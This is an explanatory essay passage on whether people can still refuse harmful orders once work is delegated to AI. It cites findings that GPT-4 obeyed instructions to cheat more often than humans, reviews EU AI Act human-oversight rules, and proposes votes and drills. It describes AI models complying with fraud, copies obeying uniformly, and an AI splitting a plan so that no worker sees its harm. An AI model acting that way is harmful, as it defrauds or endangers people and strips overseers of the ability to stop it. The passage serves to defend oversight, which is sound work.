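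The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that nearly all the agents followed honest instructions. The table shows its figures for how many followed instructions to cheat as much as possible.

| Task | People who cheated fully | GPT-4 cheated fully |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income | 26% | 61% |

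Differences in wording don't explain the gap. When Köbis and colleagues gave people the instructions meant for machines, and machines the instructions meant for people, the results were similar. They think that people, unlike machines, feel moral discomfort when they cheat.

If a firm's managers gave 100 orders to hide all of its income, these figures suggest that people would carry out 26 and GPT-4 would carry out 61. Replacing the accounts department with AI could therefore more than double the fraud, even if the managers gave no more orders.

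People might also cheat more when they delegate to a machine. In a related experiment, 95% of people were honest when they reported die rolls themselves. That share fell to about 75% when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about 50% when they trained it by choosing example data, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A manager who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to ask anyone to cheat, so employees have no order to refuse.

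The exact percentages probably don't apply to real firms. The stakes were a few cents and the agents were strangers, whereas an accountant who might lose her job could be more willing to cheat. The models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are also old by 2026, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. But a firm can still use the method before it replaces staff, by giving its employees and its AI the same dishonest instructions in a harmless test and comparing how often each refuses.

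Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models more honest by adding warnings. General reminders about fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4 but much less well on the other three. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the participant's instructions, worked best. Such bans are hard to use widely because somebody has to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and write a ban for it. Whoever controls the software also decides whether to add the ban, and in the town that could be the mayor.

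Ten copies of an AI model are also a weaker safeguard than ten people who refuse at the same rate. The copies will probably react to an order in much the same way, so if one obeys, the rest are likely to obey too. If they refuse, the mayor can reword the order and try again within seconds, usually without any risk that a copy will warn the neighbours. But Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence. If the town keeps logs that the mayor can't delete, an auditor could find every version of the order she tried.

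Developers could train models to refuse harmful orders more reliably, which would restore some of the protection. But the developer would then decide which orders the AI systems doing the town's engineering work reject. And if a misaligned AI is running the plan, copies of that AI might not refuse at all.

### What European law requires

A town could also keep a person in place who can overrule the AI. The EU's AI Act requires this for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI that assigns work according to people's behaviour or personal traits. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, ignore or reverse its output in any particular situation, and bring it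 to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

For AI that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for policing, migration, asylum and border control. The checks need to be separate because a second checker who simply agrees with the first catches no additional false matches. If each checker misses 30% of false matches and they work independently, both miss only 9%.

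Article 14 also explicitly mentions automation bias and says that overseers must be able to stay aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of that mention. Awareness alone may not change much, since telling people in the income-guessing experiment how often the AI was right overall didn't help them reject its wrong suggestions.

There is little direct evidence on whether overseers appointed under the Act would step in when they should, partly because the duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assigning work, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025)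 says it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers have recognised their own automation bias.

Evidence from other settings suggests that people who can overrule a machine may do so too little or too much. Many participants followed a faulty robot in a staged emergency, while the merchants at the car parts retailer overruled their software so often that profits fell. A regulator therefore can't judge an overseer by how often she steps in. A better test would be to plant some harmful orders, like the errors in the fire drill, among ordinary ones and compare how many of each kind she stops.

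The overseer also needs enough time. Someone who has to approve 400 orders in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and Article 14 sets no minimum review time. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for close human oversight, and they expect firms that insist on it to fall behind those that don't.

Even good oversight under Article 14 is better suited to catching an AI's mistakes than to stopping a person who uses an AI to do harm. The article requires that the overseer can overrule the AI, but it doesn't give the engineer who receives the order a right to refuse it. It also does little to protect the town if the overseer works for the person behind the plan. The mayor, for example, could appoint a loyal deputy who would approve every order. Article 14 doesn't protect an overseer from dismissal for overruling the AI, although the Platform Work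 Directive does protect staff who do so at the companies it covers.

### When refusal blocks a good plan

Requiring many people to comply protects the town from the mayor, but it can also hurt the town. Suppose sewage is leaking into a water main, and ten operators must each close a valve within an hour. If each operator has a 64% chance of complying, the plan again has about a 1% chance of working. Even if each complies 95% of the time, all ten comply only about 60% of the time. If a town makes it easy for any one person to block a plan, good plans will sometimes fail, and in an emergency this can kill people.

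Requiring most people, but not all, to agree reduces this problem. Suppose the valves close automatically once seven of the ten operators confirm the order. If each operator would confirm a good order 95% of the time and a harmful one 40% of the time, good orders go through 99.9% of the time and harmful ones about 5% of the time. If all ten had to confirm, harmful orders would almost never go through, but about 40% of good ones would fail.

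The vote protects people only if the operators can tell good orders from bad. If each operator would confirm either kind 85% of the time, either kind will pass 95% of the time. The operators need information that doesn't come from the AI, such as a separate reading from the water main, and they should vote before seeing one another's votes.

Refusing can also do much more harm in some cases than others. If an engineer refuses to cut off a district's water, the residents keep their supply while someone looks into the order, and she can still close the valve an hour later. If people refuse to leave a burning building, they may not get another chance. A stop button doesn't help there either, because halting the evacuation leaves people in danger. It is therefore reasonable to make refusal easy where a delay does little harm, and to expect people to act first and object later where a delay could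 do serious harm.

That exception can be abused, since anyone with a harmful plan can claim there is an emergency. The mayor could say the district's pipes are contaminated. The town can limit the damage by deciding in advance which actions count as emergency measures, who outside the mayor's office can confirm the danger, and when the measures expire. A 12-hour limit on shutting off water would give the operators time to deal with a real leak but make it hard for the mayor to punish a district for a month.

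### What to check

Someone judging whether people could still refuse a planning AI's orders should look at five things.

| What people need | How to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what the plan does | Ask workers what their task is for and who ordered it | Each person sees only a harmless piece |
| Time to think | Compare the deadline with how long it takes to check an order | Every order is urgent |
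| An alternative | Find out what happens if someone says no | Refusing means losing a home or an income, or leaves no safe way to act |
| Protection for those who refuse | Look at what happened to the last people who refused | They lost their jobs, or nobody has ever refused |
| Roles that are hard to fill or automate | Count the other people and machines that could do each task | The AI can replace anyone within an hour |

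Knowledge is the easiest of these for an AI to take away. It could ask one contractor to service a valve, another to update an address list and a third to put up a fence, and none would have reason to object. Workers who know only their own part of a plan can't protect anyone from it, so someone independent of both the mayor and the AI should be able to see the whole plan and tell them about it.

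An organisation can test the rest with a drill. The water company could send an improper order for a valve that isn't connected to anything and record who questions it, whom they tell and how long a manager takes to respond. It should agree on such tests with staff beforehand, without saying when they will happen. If several engineers refuse but their reports all go to the mayor's office, they have shown good judgement but have no way to stop the plan.

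It should also recount the people who could stop a shut-off whenever it automates a role or moves work to outside contractors. Each motorised valve may save money and make the water supply more reliable, but after ten years of sensible improvements the town could have only two such people left, without anyone having decided that two were enough.
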